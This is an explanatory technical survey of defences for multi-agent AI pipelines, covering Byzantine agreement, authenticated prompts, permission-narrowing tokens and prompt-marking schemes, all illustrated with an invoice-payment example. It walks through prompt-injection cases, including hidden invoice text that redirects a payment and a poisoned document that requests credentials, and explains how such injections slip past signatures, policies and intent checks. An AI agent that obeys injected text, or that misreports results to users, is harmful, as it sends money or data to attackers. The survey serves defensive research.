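The simpler remedy is a session identifier, a label unique to each run and shared by all its participants. Each participant signs the label together with the message and ignores messages with a different label. The commander then signs "run 2: retreat", which a traitor cannot reuse in run 1. Lindell and colleagues prove that with such identifiers, any polynomial number of signed agreements can run at once and tolerate any number of traitors. In the invoice pipeline, the program that starts each payment could issue a job number, which every agent's software would include in whatever it signs.

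The participants must all have the right identifier before the run begins, which may itself take a start-up phase. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Composable Byzantine Agreements with Reorder Attacks*, ask what is possible without one when the network is hostile as well. Their attacker controls m participants and also c of the channels between loyal participants. On those channels the attacker can deliver a message from one run into another, but cannot rewrite it. Agreement is then possible exactly when

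n > max(3m, 2c + 2m + 1)

The second term reflects how a participant tells which run it is in. The participant hears from n − 1 others, and up to c + m of them may appear to belong to the wrong run. The remaining n − 1 − c − m must outnumber them, so n > 2c + 2m + 1. With one traitor and no hostile channels, four participants are enough, but adding one hostile channel raises the number to six.

Signatures do not improve this bound, because the impossibility proof also covers signed protocols. The protocols that reach the bound use no signatures. *Scalable Composition of Byzantine Agreements under Reorder Attacks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for converting any protocol that is secure in a single run into one that meets the bound, even when the attacker controls when each run starts and how fast it goes. The conversion multiplies communication by roughly n, or by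 a constant factor for long messages. In a pipeline, the corresponding weakness is a message queue or proxy that carries several jobs and can deliver a correctly signed report to the wrong one.

### Loyal participants with stolen keys

A session identifier does not help if the attacker has copied a loyal participant's key, because the attacker can sign the identifier too. *A New Look at Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Generals* (Gupta, Gopal and colleagues, 2012) describes how this can happen on a computer that takes part in two runs through two separate processes. The attacker takes over the first process and uses it to read the second one's key, even if the two processes have different keys. The second process still follows the protocol, but the attacker can now sign in its name.

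Lindell and colleagues count the second process as faulty, so their theorem's guarantees do not apply to it. Gupta and colleagues object that the protocol is meant to imitate a broadcast channel, and a real one would deliver the commander's order to every honest listener, including those with stolen keys. They therefore require the second process to agree with the loyal participants. Under this requirement, session identifiers restore only part of the tolerance. Parallel runs are impossible if n < 2m and possible if n ≥ 2m, where m is the maximum total number of participants the attacker can take over across the runs.

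*Authenticated Broadcast with a Partially Compromised Public-Key Infrastructure*, by Gordon, Katz and colleagues, studies stolen keys in a single run and gives a short proof for three participants. Alice is the commander, and Bob and Carol are the lieutenants. The attacker may take over Alice, or take over one lieutenant and steal Alice's key. The proof uses two copies of Alice's program with the same key. One has input 0 and exchanges messages only with Bob, while the other has input 1 and exchanges messages only with Carol. Bob and Carol communicate with each other as usual.

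Carol must output 1, because she could be dealing with an honest Alice whose input is 1 and a dishonest Bob who is running the other copy with the stolen key. By the same reasoning, Bob must output 0. But a dishonest Alice could be running both copies herself, in which case Bob and Carol fail to agree as required.

For larger groups, let m be the number of traitors and k the number of loyal participants whose keys the attacker holds. If k is at least 1, a protocol exists exactly when

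2m + min(m, k) < n

The table gives the smallest group that satisfies this condition.

| Traitors | No stolen keys | One stolen key | Two stolen keys | Three stolen keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any size | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Any size | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | Any size | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Signed agreement can tolerate any number of traitors, but a single stolen key removes that guarantee. Once the attacker has as many stolen keys as traitors, the group must be as large as it would be without signatures.

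Between these extremes, signatures still help, but the participants have to count them. In the protocol by Gordon and colleagues, the commander signs the order, every lieutenant countersigns it and sends it to all the others, and then everyone forwards the countersigned copies. A lieutenant accepts an order if n − m − 1 participants countersigned it for him directly and fewer than that countersigned the opposite order. Suppose two of six participants are traitors and the attacker has stolen the loyal commander's key. The three loyal lieutenants all countersign the true order, which meets the threshold of three. The attacker can produce only two countersignatures on a false order, one from each traitor.

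No two loyal lieutenants can accept opposite orders in this protocol, because each forwards the countersignatures that convinced him. Some may still be undecided. A known procedure without signatures then brings everyone to the same decision if fewer than half the participants are traitors.

The formula also explains Gupta and colleagues' bound. An attacker who can take over m participants does best to put m − 1 of them in one run and use the last to steal a key through another run. The condition becomes 2(m − 1) + 1 < n, or n ≥ 2m. Oddly, this attack is harder to withstand than m traitors in the same run, because the protocol doesn't have to protect traitors but must still protect the participant whose key was stolen.

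The impossibility result by Gupta and colleagues is better supported than their protocol for n ≥ 2m. The protocol builds on an earlier one that appears to be flawed, according to Gordon and colleagues, because its analysis doesn't account for a loyal participant receiving a message that carries its own valid signature but that it never signed. The bound may well be right even if that proof needs repair, since Gordon and colleagues have a different protocol that reaches the corresponding threshold in a single run.

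Gordon and colleagues also show that the designer needs to know m and k separately, because a single protocol that handles every combination within the threshold exists only for groups of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 or 12. They assume that the attacker cannot impersonate a loyal participant on its direct connections to others, which could use separate keys. In the invoice pipeline, the checker would be a loyal participant with a stolen key if another job on its server copied its signing key while the checker went on comparing accounts correctly.

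### Messages that arrive late

SM(m) relies on time-outs, which don't work if nobody knows how long a message can take.

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) defines two situations between a network with a known limit on delivery times and one with no limit. In the first, a limit exists, but the participants do not know it. In the second, they know the limit, but it holds only after some unknown moment. Loyal participants must never disagree, however late messages are, but they only have to reach a decision once the limit holds. Guessing a limit is unsafe because, if the guess is too short, loyal participants soon count as faulty and the protocol no longer guarantees that they agree.

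Dwork and colleagues prove that in both situations agreement requires n ≥ 3m + 1, with or without signatures. To see why with the three generals, suppose the commander signs "attack" and Lieutenant 2 has crashed. Lieutenant 1 can't wait for him forever, so he eventually attacks. Likewise, if the commander signs "retreat" and Lieutenant 1 has crashed, Lieutenant 2 eventually retreats.

Now suppose that both lieutenants are loyal and the commander is a traitor. He signs "attack" for Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" for Lieutenant 2, and the network delays the messages between them. Neither lieutenant can tell whether the other has crashed or his messages are just late, so each follows the order he received, and one attacks while the other retreats. The two signed orders still prove that the commander is a traitor, but the lieutenants compare them only after they have acted.

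A fourth general makes agreement possible. Each decision can then require the support of three of the four generals. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of those is loyal and will not support two conflicting orders.

Signatures still provide some benefit when messages arrive within a known time limit and only the participants' speeds are uncertain. Dwork and colleagues show that agreement on an order signed by the commander then requires 2m + 1 participants instead of 3m + 1. If delivery times or speeds have no limit, earlier work they cite shows that no deterministic protocol can tolerate even one crash. An agent may answer in seconds or spend an hour on tool calls, so a payer that infers something from another agent's silence is relying on a time limit that may not hold.

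### Hardware that prevents equivocation

The traitorous commander succeeded by signing two orders for the same occasion. A small trusted device, such as a counter that never attaches the same number to two messages, can prevent this. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) defines non-equivocation to mean that if messages M and M′ from the same sender both pass the check for number k, then M = M′.

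Designers of such devices had reported that the devices reduced the number of participants needed from 3m + 1 to 2m + 1 on networks with no time limit on message delivery. Clement and colleagues prove that the devices cannot do this without transferable signatures, which every participant can check and which remain convincing when somebody passes them on. HMAC tags are not transferable.

Suppose three generals have the devices but no transferable signatures. The loyal commander orders an attack, but his message to Lieutenant 2 is delayed. Lieutenant 1 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 2 that the order was to retreat. The device does not stop him because he never contradicts himself. Lieutenant 2 cannot check the report, and he can't keep waiting for the commander, who might have ordered a retreat and then crashed. Lieutenant 2 therefore retreats while the commander attacks.

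Transferable signatures would have exposed this lie, but they do not prevent a commander from signing two orders, as the example with the slow network showed. With both transferable signatures and a way to prevent conflicting orders, 2m + 1 participants are enough to tolerate m traitors. Clement and colleagues show how to convert any protocol that tolerates m crashes into one that tolerates m traitors, with the same number of participants and messages, although the messages become much longer. In the converted protocol, a recipient accepts a message only if the sender's program could have produced it from valid messages the sender had received. In a pipeline, numbered and signed messages could stop a planner from naming two accounts for one invoice, but the payer generally cannot recompute a language model's report to check it this way.

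Ben-David and Nayak (2021) point out in *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* that the figure of 2m + 1 applies only to weak agreement, in which a faulty participant's proposal can count as a valid decision. Strong consensus, which protects a unanimous proposal by the loyal participants, still requires n > 3m when messages may be late. Strong consensus would usually be the better choice for a panel of agents that each judge an invoice and then vote.

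The devices also differ in strength. Trusted counters and logs prevent contradictory messages, but if more than one participant may be faulty, a slow network can still keep two loyal participants unaware of each other. Shared memory can prevent both problems if each participant can write only in its own space and everyone can read all of the memory. If two participants each write a message and then read the other's space, whichever writes second will find the first one's message. A job record with one protected field per agent would give a pipeline this property, as long as the agents' software always writes before it reads.

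### Participants who join without a known key

So far everyone has known who the participants are, but *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2021) studies systems such as Bitcoin, which anybody can join under any number of identities. Agreement with m traitors can take m + 1 rounds in the worst case, so no fixed number of rounds is enough if the number of traitors is unlimited. These systems therefore limit the attacker's share of a resource such as computing power or money at stake.

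Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that no deterministic protocol can work in an open system, even if messages are signed and arrive on time and the attacker has only a very small share of the resource. The attacker can still spread that share over many identities. Randomized protocols can accept a small chance of failure, but they cannot work either if messages may be late and nobody knows the total amount of the resource, as with computing power in Bitcoin. A pipeline comes close to this setting if its planner accepts agents from outside the company without a register of who may take part.

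A fixed list of participants is not enough if they don't know each other's public keys in advance. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden report a 1996 result by Malte Borcherding that agreement is then impossible for n ≤ 3m, even though everyone can sign. A traitorous commander can give each lieutenant a different public key and sign a different order with each. When Lieutenant 1 shows his order to Lieutenant 2, the signature does not match the key that Lieutenant 2 has for the commander. Lieutenant 2 can't tell whether Lieutenant 1 made up both the key and the order. An agent that learns another agent's key from that agent's first message has the same problem.

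In many systems only some of the participants have registered keys. Lenzen, Loss and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Consensus in the Partially Authenticated Setting*, determine how much this helps when s of the n participants are registered. For strong consensus on a punctual network, the largest number of traitors is

m = max(⌈s/2⌉, ⌈n/3⌉) − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Ten participants without keys can tolerate three traitors. Registering eight of them changes nothing, and registering nine raises the number to four.

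Registration helps more if the commander who sends the order is registered. A participant without a key can't add a signature to the chain, but a single loyal participant with a key can extend it for everybody. The difficult case is when all s registered participants are traitors. At most m − s of the other n − s participants are then traitors, and this group can reach agreement with an unsigned protocol if fewer than a third of its members are traitors. This gives the condition 3m < n + 2s. With ten participants, four of them registered, the group can tolerate five traitors. Lenzen and colleagues prove that no deterministic protocol can do better, except in some cases with very few unregistered participants, and they also rule out certain randomized protocols. A pipeline has this mixed form when the company's own agents hold registered keys and work alongside outside tools that have none.

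### Signing only some of the rounds

Participants could also all hold keys but sign only in some rounds. Borcherding (1995), in *On the number of authenticated rounds in Byzantine Agreement*, calculated how many signed rounds a protocol needs. The number needed to tolerate traitors in half of the group grows only logarithmically with the group's size. Each traitor beyond half requires about two more signed rounds. A company might likewise have its agents sign only some handovers. However, Borcherding's result concerns participants that relay a commander's message, so it does not identify which handovers are safe to leave unsigned when each agent writes a new instruction.

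## The case for signing every instruction and checking it outside the model

Signed agreement protects an order that every relay copies word for word, but an agent usually writes a new instruction for the next agent. In two February 2026 papers, one on prompts and context and the other on workflows, Rajagopalan and Rao extend signatures to these pipelines by attaching a list of permissions to each instruction. A program can easily check whether the new instruction's permissions go beyond the original's, even though no program can reliably tell whether the agent rephrased the instruction faithfully.

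### An unpredictable model and a predictable check

Many defences against prompt injection look for suspicious text. Rajagopalan and Rao object that developers then have to anticipate every attack, and they put the detection rate of such filters at 60% to 80%. They accept that the model is unpredictable and let it read anything and propose any tool call. A policy enforcement point in front of each tool runs the call only if it has a valid signature and the policies allow it.

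Similarly, an operating system can't predict what a program will do, so it checks each request to open a file or use the network. The design builds on authenticated system calls, an earlier technique in which each request to the operating system carries a policy and a code that shows nobody has altered the request.

This approach is appealing because the check holds however persuasive the injected text is. If company policy bars the payer from the payroll files, an email may convince the payer to ask for them, but no wording can get that request past the enforcement point. Rajagopalan and Rao write, "Breaking the system requires breaking cryptography, not crafting clever prompts." They allow for an attacker who controls application code and has stolen some agents' private keys, but they assume that nobody can forge signatures, that the services storing keys and policies are sound, and that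 every tool call passes through an enforcement point that works correctly.

### Contents of an authenticated prompt

An authenticated prompt is an instruction with a record of its origin and its limits. In the invoice pipeline, the planner's instruction to the payer would have these fields:

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The instruction in ordinary language | "Pay the approved invoices" |
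| Identifier | A unique label | Prompt 1 |
| Parent | Identifier, text and signature of the prompt it came from | The clerk's request, prompt 0 |
| Root | The same details for the prompt that began the workflow | Also the clerk's request |
| Policy | The permissions that go with the instruction | Payments up to €5,000 |
| Signature | The sending agent's signature over the prompt | The planner's signature |

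The clerk's request has no parent and is its own root. Its signature is

σ = Sign(H(text ‖ id ‖ policy ‖ metadata), K)

where H is a hash function and K is the private key of the agent that receives the request. The clerk does not sign the words herself. She logs in, and the software works out the first policy from her role, the company's rules and any limits she has set. A valid root signature therefore shows what the agent's software recorded in her session.

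When the planner derives a new prompt, its software copies in the details of the parent and the root, computes a narrower policy and signs the result. Each prompt stores only its parent and its root, so its size does not grow with the length of the chain, but the record omits the steps in between. If the planner instructs the checker, the checker instructs the payer, and the payer calls the bank, the call carries the checker's instruction and the clerk's request, but not the planner's instruction.

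The stored fields also omit the parent's policy, although the parent's signature covers it. The bank's enforcement point would need to get that policy elsewhere before it could verify the signature or confirm that the payer had narrowed the permissions.

### Permissions that only narrow

Rajagopalan and Rao write the permissions in a policy language they call MAPL. A policy P = (R, D, C) consists of the resources it allows (R), the resources it denies (D) and conditions such as a maximum amount or a step that must come first (C). Two policies combine by intersection:

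R′ = R₁ ∩ R₂

D′ = D₁ ∪ D₂

C′ = the stricter version of each condition in C₁ and C₂

The combined policy allows a resource only if both policies allow it and neither denies it. It takes the lower of the two numerical limits and requires every step that either policy requires. When an agent derives a prompt, its software intersects the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation.

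Let π(P) be the set of operations that P permits, meaning those that match R, do not match D and satisfy C. The theorem of monotonic restriction states that for i < j

π(P₀ ∩ … ∩ Pⱼ) ⊆ π(P₀ ∩ … ∩ Pᵢ)

Adding policies never permits anything new. When one policy is added, R can only lose entries, D can only gain them, and the conditions can only become stricter, so the permitted set stays the same or shrinks. By induction, the same is true for any number of added policies.

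Under the theorem of transitive denial, a resource denied by any policy in the chain stays denied. The final denied list is the union D₀ ∪ D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dⱼ, which contains everything on each policy's list, so no combination of policies can give an agent access to something the original policy denied.

These are facts about sets, so they hold whatever the model does, provided someone computes the intersection. A manipulated agent still runs the right software, which computes the intersection whatever the attacker's text says. But a thief with a copy of the agent's key could skip that step and sign a wider policy.

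The last check comes at the tool, where the enforcement point follows this algorithm:

1. Look up the caller's public key and verify the signature on the call.
2. Read the policy that the call carries, and fetch the tool's and the organisation's policies from their own stores.
3. Intersect the three policies.
4. Refuse the call if the resource is on the denied list or missing from the allowed list.
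5. Otherwise run the tool and sign the result.

The published algorithm does not verify the parent's signature, a check the prompts paper treats as a separate layer of defence. If an implementation omitted it, a thief who signed a wider policy would escape any limits the clerk or planner had added. The tool's and the organisation's policies would still apply, because the enforcement point fetches them itself.

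### Two derivations for one payment

Suppose the clerk's request allows payments of up to €10,000. The company's policy limits automated payments to €5,000 and requires someone to have verified the account. The bank tool's own policy allows up to €20,000 but no foreign transfers. The permissions then narrow twice on the way to the bank:

| | Clerk's request | Planner's instruction to the payer | Payer's call to the bank |
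|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Read invoices, read supplier register, make payments | Read supplier register, make payments | Make payments |
| Denied | Payroll files | Payroll files, standing orders | Payroll files, standing orders, foreign transfers |
| Largest payment | €10,000 | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| Required first | Clerk has logged in | Clerk has logged in, account verified | Clerk has logged in, account verified |

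If the hidden text in the paper merchant's invoice instructs the agents to send €40,000 or open the payroll files, the enforcement points block either action, even if every model in the pipeline treats the instruction as legitimate.

But the hidden text in the example only changes the account number. The payer asks the bank to send €4,200, which is within the limit, and making payments is on the allowed list. The checker accepted the false approval and signed that it had verified the account. All the signatures are valid and the request satisfies every policy, so the money goes to the attacker.

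A further condition could stop this payment, such as requiring the account to match the merchant's entry in the supplier register. MAPL can restrict the parameters of a call, and administrators can add verifiers, which are extra checks in ordinary code. But someone has to think of the condition, and the theorems cannot show that it is missing. In MAPL, a missing policy adds no constraint, so if the company had never written its policy, the limit in the example would stay at €10,000 and nobody would have to verify the account.

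### The order of steps

An authenticated context is a signed record of what an agent has done in a session. It belongs to one logged-in user and starts with a label, a sequence number of zero, a hash of the initial state, and an empty list of attestations. Each tool call adds a link to the hash chain and raises the sequence number by one. It also produces an attestation containing the caller's signature, the tool's signature, and the hashes from before and after the call.

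The label serves as a session identifier, so an attacker cannot reuse a signed approval for one invoice in another job. The sequence number prevents reuse within the same job, because an enforcement point rejects any number not higher than those it has already processed. A company that pays forty invoices in parallel would probably need a separate context for each, because with a shared context the enforcement point would reject call 7 if it arrived after call 8.

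Policies can also require particular attestations. In one of Rajagopalan and Rao's samples, an agent can write a financial report only after an analysis step finishes, and email it only after the report step finishes. A policy can limit an attestation's age too, for example to five minutes. These rules would stop a manipulated payer from skipping the checker, but the checker could still reach the wrong answer.

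### Older tokens and new delegation schemes

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) traces the idea of passing on limited permissions to Norm Hardy's 1988 paper on the confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority. An agent that obeys an injected instruction is a confused deputy. The proposed remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token for one specific permission, which a program must present instead of relying on its identity.

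Macaroons, which date from 2014, are tokens that any holder can restrict further before passing them on. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, explain how they use a chain of HMAC tags. For the invoice pipeline, the chain might be

s₀ = HMAC(secret, "job 17")

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "payments only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "at most €5,000")

The issuer keeps the secret and gives the planner s₀. The planner adds "payments only" and passes on the list of restrictions with s₁, but keeps s₀ to itself. The payer can add a restriction and compute s₂, but it can't remove "payments only" because it would have to work backwards from s₁ to s₀. The issuer checks the token by recomputing the whole chain from the secret.

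The main advantage of macaroons is that agents can narrow a token's permissions without contacting anybody. A JSON Web Token, the usual signed token on the web, cannot be changed after signing, so each agent passes on all of the token's permissions. The OAuth token exchange standard allows narrowing, but each step needs a request to a central server. Veski and colleagues found that delegation was 30 times faster with macaroons than with token exchange.

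Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP* that anyone who checks a macaroon needs the secret and could therefore forge one. Biscuit tokens avoid this with public-key signatures. Each holder appends a signed block, and *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes how these blocks can contain conditions in a small logic language. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests either macaroons or Biscuits as the basis for tokens that agents pass down long delegation chains.

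Such schemes are needed in practice. Prakash cites a scan that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 servers offering tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. His protocol uses Biscuits. In his worked example, a user's system issues a token that allows searching and sending email, has a budget of 500 cents, and expires after 30 minutes. The coordinating agent narrows it to searching and 100 cents, gives a reason for the delegation, and passes it to a specialist. The search server then verifies the whole chain.

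Prakash tried six kinds of attack on the protocol 100 times each, and the protocol rejected all 600 attempts. An ordinary signed web token stopped four of the six kinds, but it did not stop an agent that delegated more often than the user allowed or one that left the reason blank.

The budget in his token is a limit on what the token authorizes, not a running total, so another program has to add up the spending. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao have a gateway count the calls instead. Their rule for a token that an agent passes on is

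a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The action a and the resource r stay the same, while the number of calls b and the expiry time e may not increase. The number of further delegations d must fall with each delegation, which limits the length of the chain.

Rajagopalan and Rao also apply their policy intersection to delegation, so an agent receives a permission only if the delegator grants it and the agent already has it. *InterSAGE* (2026) likewise reduces each delegation to a set intersection and a signature check, which avoids running a logic program at every step.

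All these schemes stop an agent from gaining permissions. Prakash states that his token cannot prevent an agent from misusing the permissions it has or reporting false results. The altered invoice is such a case, since the payer's job requires permission to make payments.

### What the tests measured

For the paper on prompts, the two authors tested 24 attack variants in six categories: injected instructions, disguised text, gradual shifts in meaning, false entries in the context, harmful sequences of harmless tool calls, and replays. They report that the system detected every attack, raised no false alarms, and added 1.8% overhead. They held back the full evaluation until the paper's acceptance.

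The paper on workflows reports the same perfect score on 174 test cases. These cases come from only 11 attack patterns in 18 variants, which Rajagopalan and Rao repeated across different agent frameworks and configurations. The repetition helps show that the software works with each framework, but it adds little evidence about new attacks. In the evaluation section, Rajagopalan and Rao do not state how many legitimate operations they tested, so their report of zero false alarms is hard to interpret. They leave a fuller evaluation, including experience with large deployments, to another paper.

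Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, which offers the system as a product, and Rao is at ROOST.tools. At least one of them therefore has a commercial interest in the results, and they also chose the attacks.

Rajagopalan and Rao sort the 11 attack patterns by what stops them, which is more informative than the perfect scores. Cryptography alone stops one, an attack on login sessions. Policies stop the other ten, including prompt injection. In one example, a poisoned document causes the model to request a file of credentials. The request carries a valid signature, and the enforcement point refuses it only because a policy denies access to files with "credential" in their names. The signatures help here mainly by preventing an attacker from changing the policy or impersonating another agent.

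There is better evidence for the general approach of checking permissions at the tool. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested their system on two public benchmarks, AgentDojo with 949 attacked tasks and InjecAgent with 1,054:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Drop in completed tasks when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
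| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

These are large reductions, although each figure comes from a single run. Some of the remaining attacks only changed what the agent told the user, which a check on tool calls cannot catch. The rest exploited gaps in the policies, such as an unprotected sensitive argument. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies before the tests and did not adjust them afterwards, but they had the benchmarks' lists of tools and user tasks to work from. A company would rarely know all its agents' tasks in advance.

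### A valid chain with a poisoned page in it

The altered invoice passes the hash chain's check because the file tool returned its text exactly as stored. The prompts paper lists signature checks as the defence against injected instructions, because an attacker's text has no valid signature. That would be enough if the attacker's text had to reach the tool as a separate prompt. In an indirect injection, however, the model reads the text as data and writes a tool call under its influence, which the agent's software then signs. Rajagopalan and Rao reply that an attacker who has corrupted the model's reasoning still can't go beyond what the policy permits. That limits the damage but doesn't stop the injection.

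Keyfactor, which sells signing services, does not recommend signing everything. Its explainer *What is Prompt Signing?* recommends signing an input only if someone writes it before execution, an authorized issuer is identifiable and an unauthorized version would be dangerous. It advises against signing tool results, retrieved documents and users' chat messages. Its list of things to sign includes system prompts, approvals and task handovers between agents but not text generated by a language model, even though a handover in a pipeline is usually text that a model has just generated. Keyfactor also says that a signature does not prove an instruction safe.

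*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats a registry entry as evidence only that a resource exists. Authority to use the resource has to come from the original grant or from a verified record of the workflow's earlier steps. A tool's output can serve as such evidence once a controller has checked it against what the tool actually returned. This prevents a model from gaining authority with a reference it made up. But the check alone would not expose the attacker's account number, because the file tool really did return it.

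Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also consider whether a value comes from a trusted source. Under their sample banking policy, an agent can get a token to send money only for a declared purpose, such as paying a bill, and only after checking the balance. The token is valid for one call within 30 seconds. The policy also marks the recipient as a protected argument, so the system refuses the payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted content.

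If the paper merchant's register entry counts as trusted and the invoice does not, this rule stops the payment to the attacker. It would also stop a legitimate payment to a new supplier whose account appears only on its invoice. If the policy's author mistakenly labels the invoice text as trusted, the attack still succeeds.

### A model checks the intent

An instruction can stay within its permissions and still depart from what the user wanted. One example in the prompts paper is a request for "authentication files" from an attacker who wants passwords. To catch such cases, the system can have a language model score, from 0 to 1, how far the current operation has drifted from the root prompt. In a variant, three models judge the operation and the system blocks it if two of them object.

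This brings back the unpredictability that the rest of the design avoids. The paper's defense is that the model is a measuring instrument, not a security boundary. It receives only operations that have passed the signature and policy checks, and it can only add refusals. This defense is sound as far as it goes, because an attacker who fools the model gains nothing that the policies would not have allowed anyway.

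However, it does not support the claim of perfect detection for gradual shifts in meaning. The prompts paper lists the guarantee for this category as cryptographic. Cryptography preserves the text of the root prompt, but a model decides whether the new operation is close enough to it. The paper also describes the score as deterministic, meaning that the same pair of texts always gets the same score, but that score can still be wrong. The check is also slow. Rajagopalan and Rao report that language-model verifiers take 150 to 500 milliseconds, compared with about 0.2 for the cryptographic operations.

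*Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks with Signed Trajectories* (2026) divides the work in the same way. Signatures authenticate records of past runs, and a language model then judges whether a new workflow is consistent with those records.

The altered invoice would probably pass the intent check. The clerk asked the pipeline to pay this week's suppliers, and a payment of €4,200 to the paper merchant fits that request. Only the account number is wrong, and her request did not mention one.

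### Someone has to write the policies

The two authors call policy writing the biggest limitation of their approach, summing it up as "garbage in, garbage out". They see their task as providing the mechanism, while users supply the policies. They say standard company rules, such as denying access to credentials, worked in their tests.

Even such simple rules are easy to get wrong. In one of the prompts paper's illustrations, a policy denies everything that matches `*credential*`, and the system blocks an attempt to read `cred.txt`. Under ordinary wildcard matching, that pattern covers only names that contain "credential", so it would not have blocked this file. To block it, the policy needs another pattern or a list of the files the agent may read.

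The number of policies is another concern. Writing a separate rule for each pair of M users and N resources would take M × N rules. Rajagopalan and Rao estimate that MAPL needs only about log M + N policies, because teams inherit from departments and departments from the company. But the logarithm gives the number of levels in an organisation, not the number of groups. If a company has 4,096 people in teams of eight, and each larger group contains eight smaller ones, it has four levels and 585 groups. Each person comes under four policies, and many groups can inherit theirs, but someone still has to write a policy for every group with special needs.

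Software can find some of the mistakes. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built an analyser that compares the rules in a policy with each other. In a customer service policy with eight permissions, it found that no agent could get permission to delete a customer, because one rule required another permission first and a different rule prohibited holding both. Such an analyser can detect contradictions and dangerous combinations, but it can't determine whether a source deserves the trust the policy's author has given it.

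A model can also choose the permissions. Veski and colleagues trained a small text encoder that compares the user's request with descriptions of all available permissions and selects the closest matches. It found exactly the right set about 90% of the time, in under 20 milliseconds, for systems with more than 3,100 possible operations. Because its only input is the user's request, text hidden in a document that an agent reads later cannot influence its choice. But about one request in ten gets the wrong set, and if that set has too few permissions, the agent cannot finish the job.

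Progent, another system for restricting agents, has a language model write a policy for each task. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's comparison on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, agents under Progent completed 68% of tasks when nobody attacked, compared with 78% under the handwritten policies. The generated policies often allowed only the values the model had expected from the task, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values.

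Exceptions are awkward too, because Rajagopalan and Rao do not allow anyone to override a policy. The theorems would no longer hold if they did. For emergencies, administrators instead create temporary groups with their own policies. One sample policy grants access for two hours and requires approval from the chief information security officer. The theorems apply to whatever policies are in force, so they do not protect against an administrator who makes a temporary policy too permissive.

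In the invoice pipeline, the most useful policy would be to pay only into accounts in the supplier register, but someone has to keep the register up to date. If the paper merchant really changes banks, its notice may arrive in the same inbox as the attacker's, and whoever updates the register must decide which to believe.

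## The case for training models to obey only marked text

A policy enforcement point checks a tool call only after the model has written it. By then the model has read the invoice, picked out an account number and written its report. Some researchers therefore want to tell the model where each passage came from, so that it follows the clerk's instructions and treats the invoice only as data. Such a model would also resist attacks that involve no forbidden tool call. For instance, some of the attacks that got past Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's permission checks only changed what the agent told the user.

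*StruQ* (Chen, Piet et al., 2024) compares prompt injection to a flaw in the early telephone network, which carried callers' voices and its own control signals on the same line. A 2600 hertz tone signalled that a caller had hung up, and a hobbyist known as Captain Crunch found he could make free calls by playing that tone into the handset. Telephone companies eventually separated the two channels so that no sound from a caller could pass for a control signal. A language model has only one channel, so any marks have to share it with the text they describe, and the model has to learn what they mean.

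### A secret word for "delete"

*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, January 2024) proposed an early form of marking. An encoder replaces each sensitive command in the user's request with a string that rarely occurs in ordinary language, so "Delete this file" becomes "toeowx this file". The model outputs the code for a real deletion when it reads the secret string, but if it reads the plain word "delete", it outputs a different code, which the surrounding program treats as an error. Emails never pass through the encoder, so a command hidden in one should produce only the error.

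Despite the name, the secret string works like a password. A digital signature depends on the whole message, so a valid signature on "delete file A" is not valid for "delete file B". Suo's string is the same every time and covers only the verb, so anyone who learns it can use it with any file. The model, rather than a separate program, recognises the string. The model also holds the secret while it reads the attacker's text, which might cause it to reveal the string. Suo acknowledges that the protection depends on the string not leaking and suggests giving each user a different set of strings.

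Suo used ChatGPT-4 as the encoder. It correctly replaced every direct and reworded command, including some in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and 96.67% of hints such as "I don't want to see this file anymore." Suo then gave the commands to ChatGPT-4, with the rules in its prompt, and to ChatGLM-6B, a small model Suo had fine-tuned. Neither model output the deletion code for any unsigned command. ChatGPT-4 also carried out every signed command, but ChatGLM-6B carried out only 86.67% of the direct ones and 73.34% of the multilingual ones.

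The attacks in this test were plain requests to delete something. An attacker who knew about the defence would probably ask for the secret string or the deletion code itself, but Suo reports no such attempts. Chen and colleagues say the effectiveness of a scheme matching this description is unclear, because nobody developed or tested a version that accepts arbitrary prompts. The altered invoice also shows the limits of marking verbs. The clerk did order a payment, so the encoder would mark her "pay" as genuine, and the attacker only needs to supply the account number.

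### Tags and signed fences

*FATH* (2024) replaces the fixed password with tags that a program generates using HMAC. One tag marks the user's instruction and another marks the outside text. The model labels its response to each instruction with a further tag showing whether the instruction was authorized, and an ordinary parser keeps only the authorized response. An attacker can't guess the tags. But the model assigns the response tags, so an attacker who confuses it about where an instruction came from may get the authorized tag attached to the response they want without knowing the tag.

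Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, uses real digital signatures. The scheme has five steps:

1. The application classifies each segment of the prompt by source. It assigns a type (instructions, content or data) and a rating (trusted, partially trusted or untrusted).
2. A program wraps the segment in a fence, a pair of XML tags that state the type and rating and can also give the source and time.
3. The program signs the content C together with this metadata M, using a private key K and a hash function H: σ = Sign(K, H(C ‖ M)).
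4. A gateway verifies every fence before the prompt goes to the model. If one signature fails, it rejects the entire prompt.
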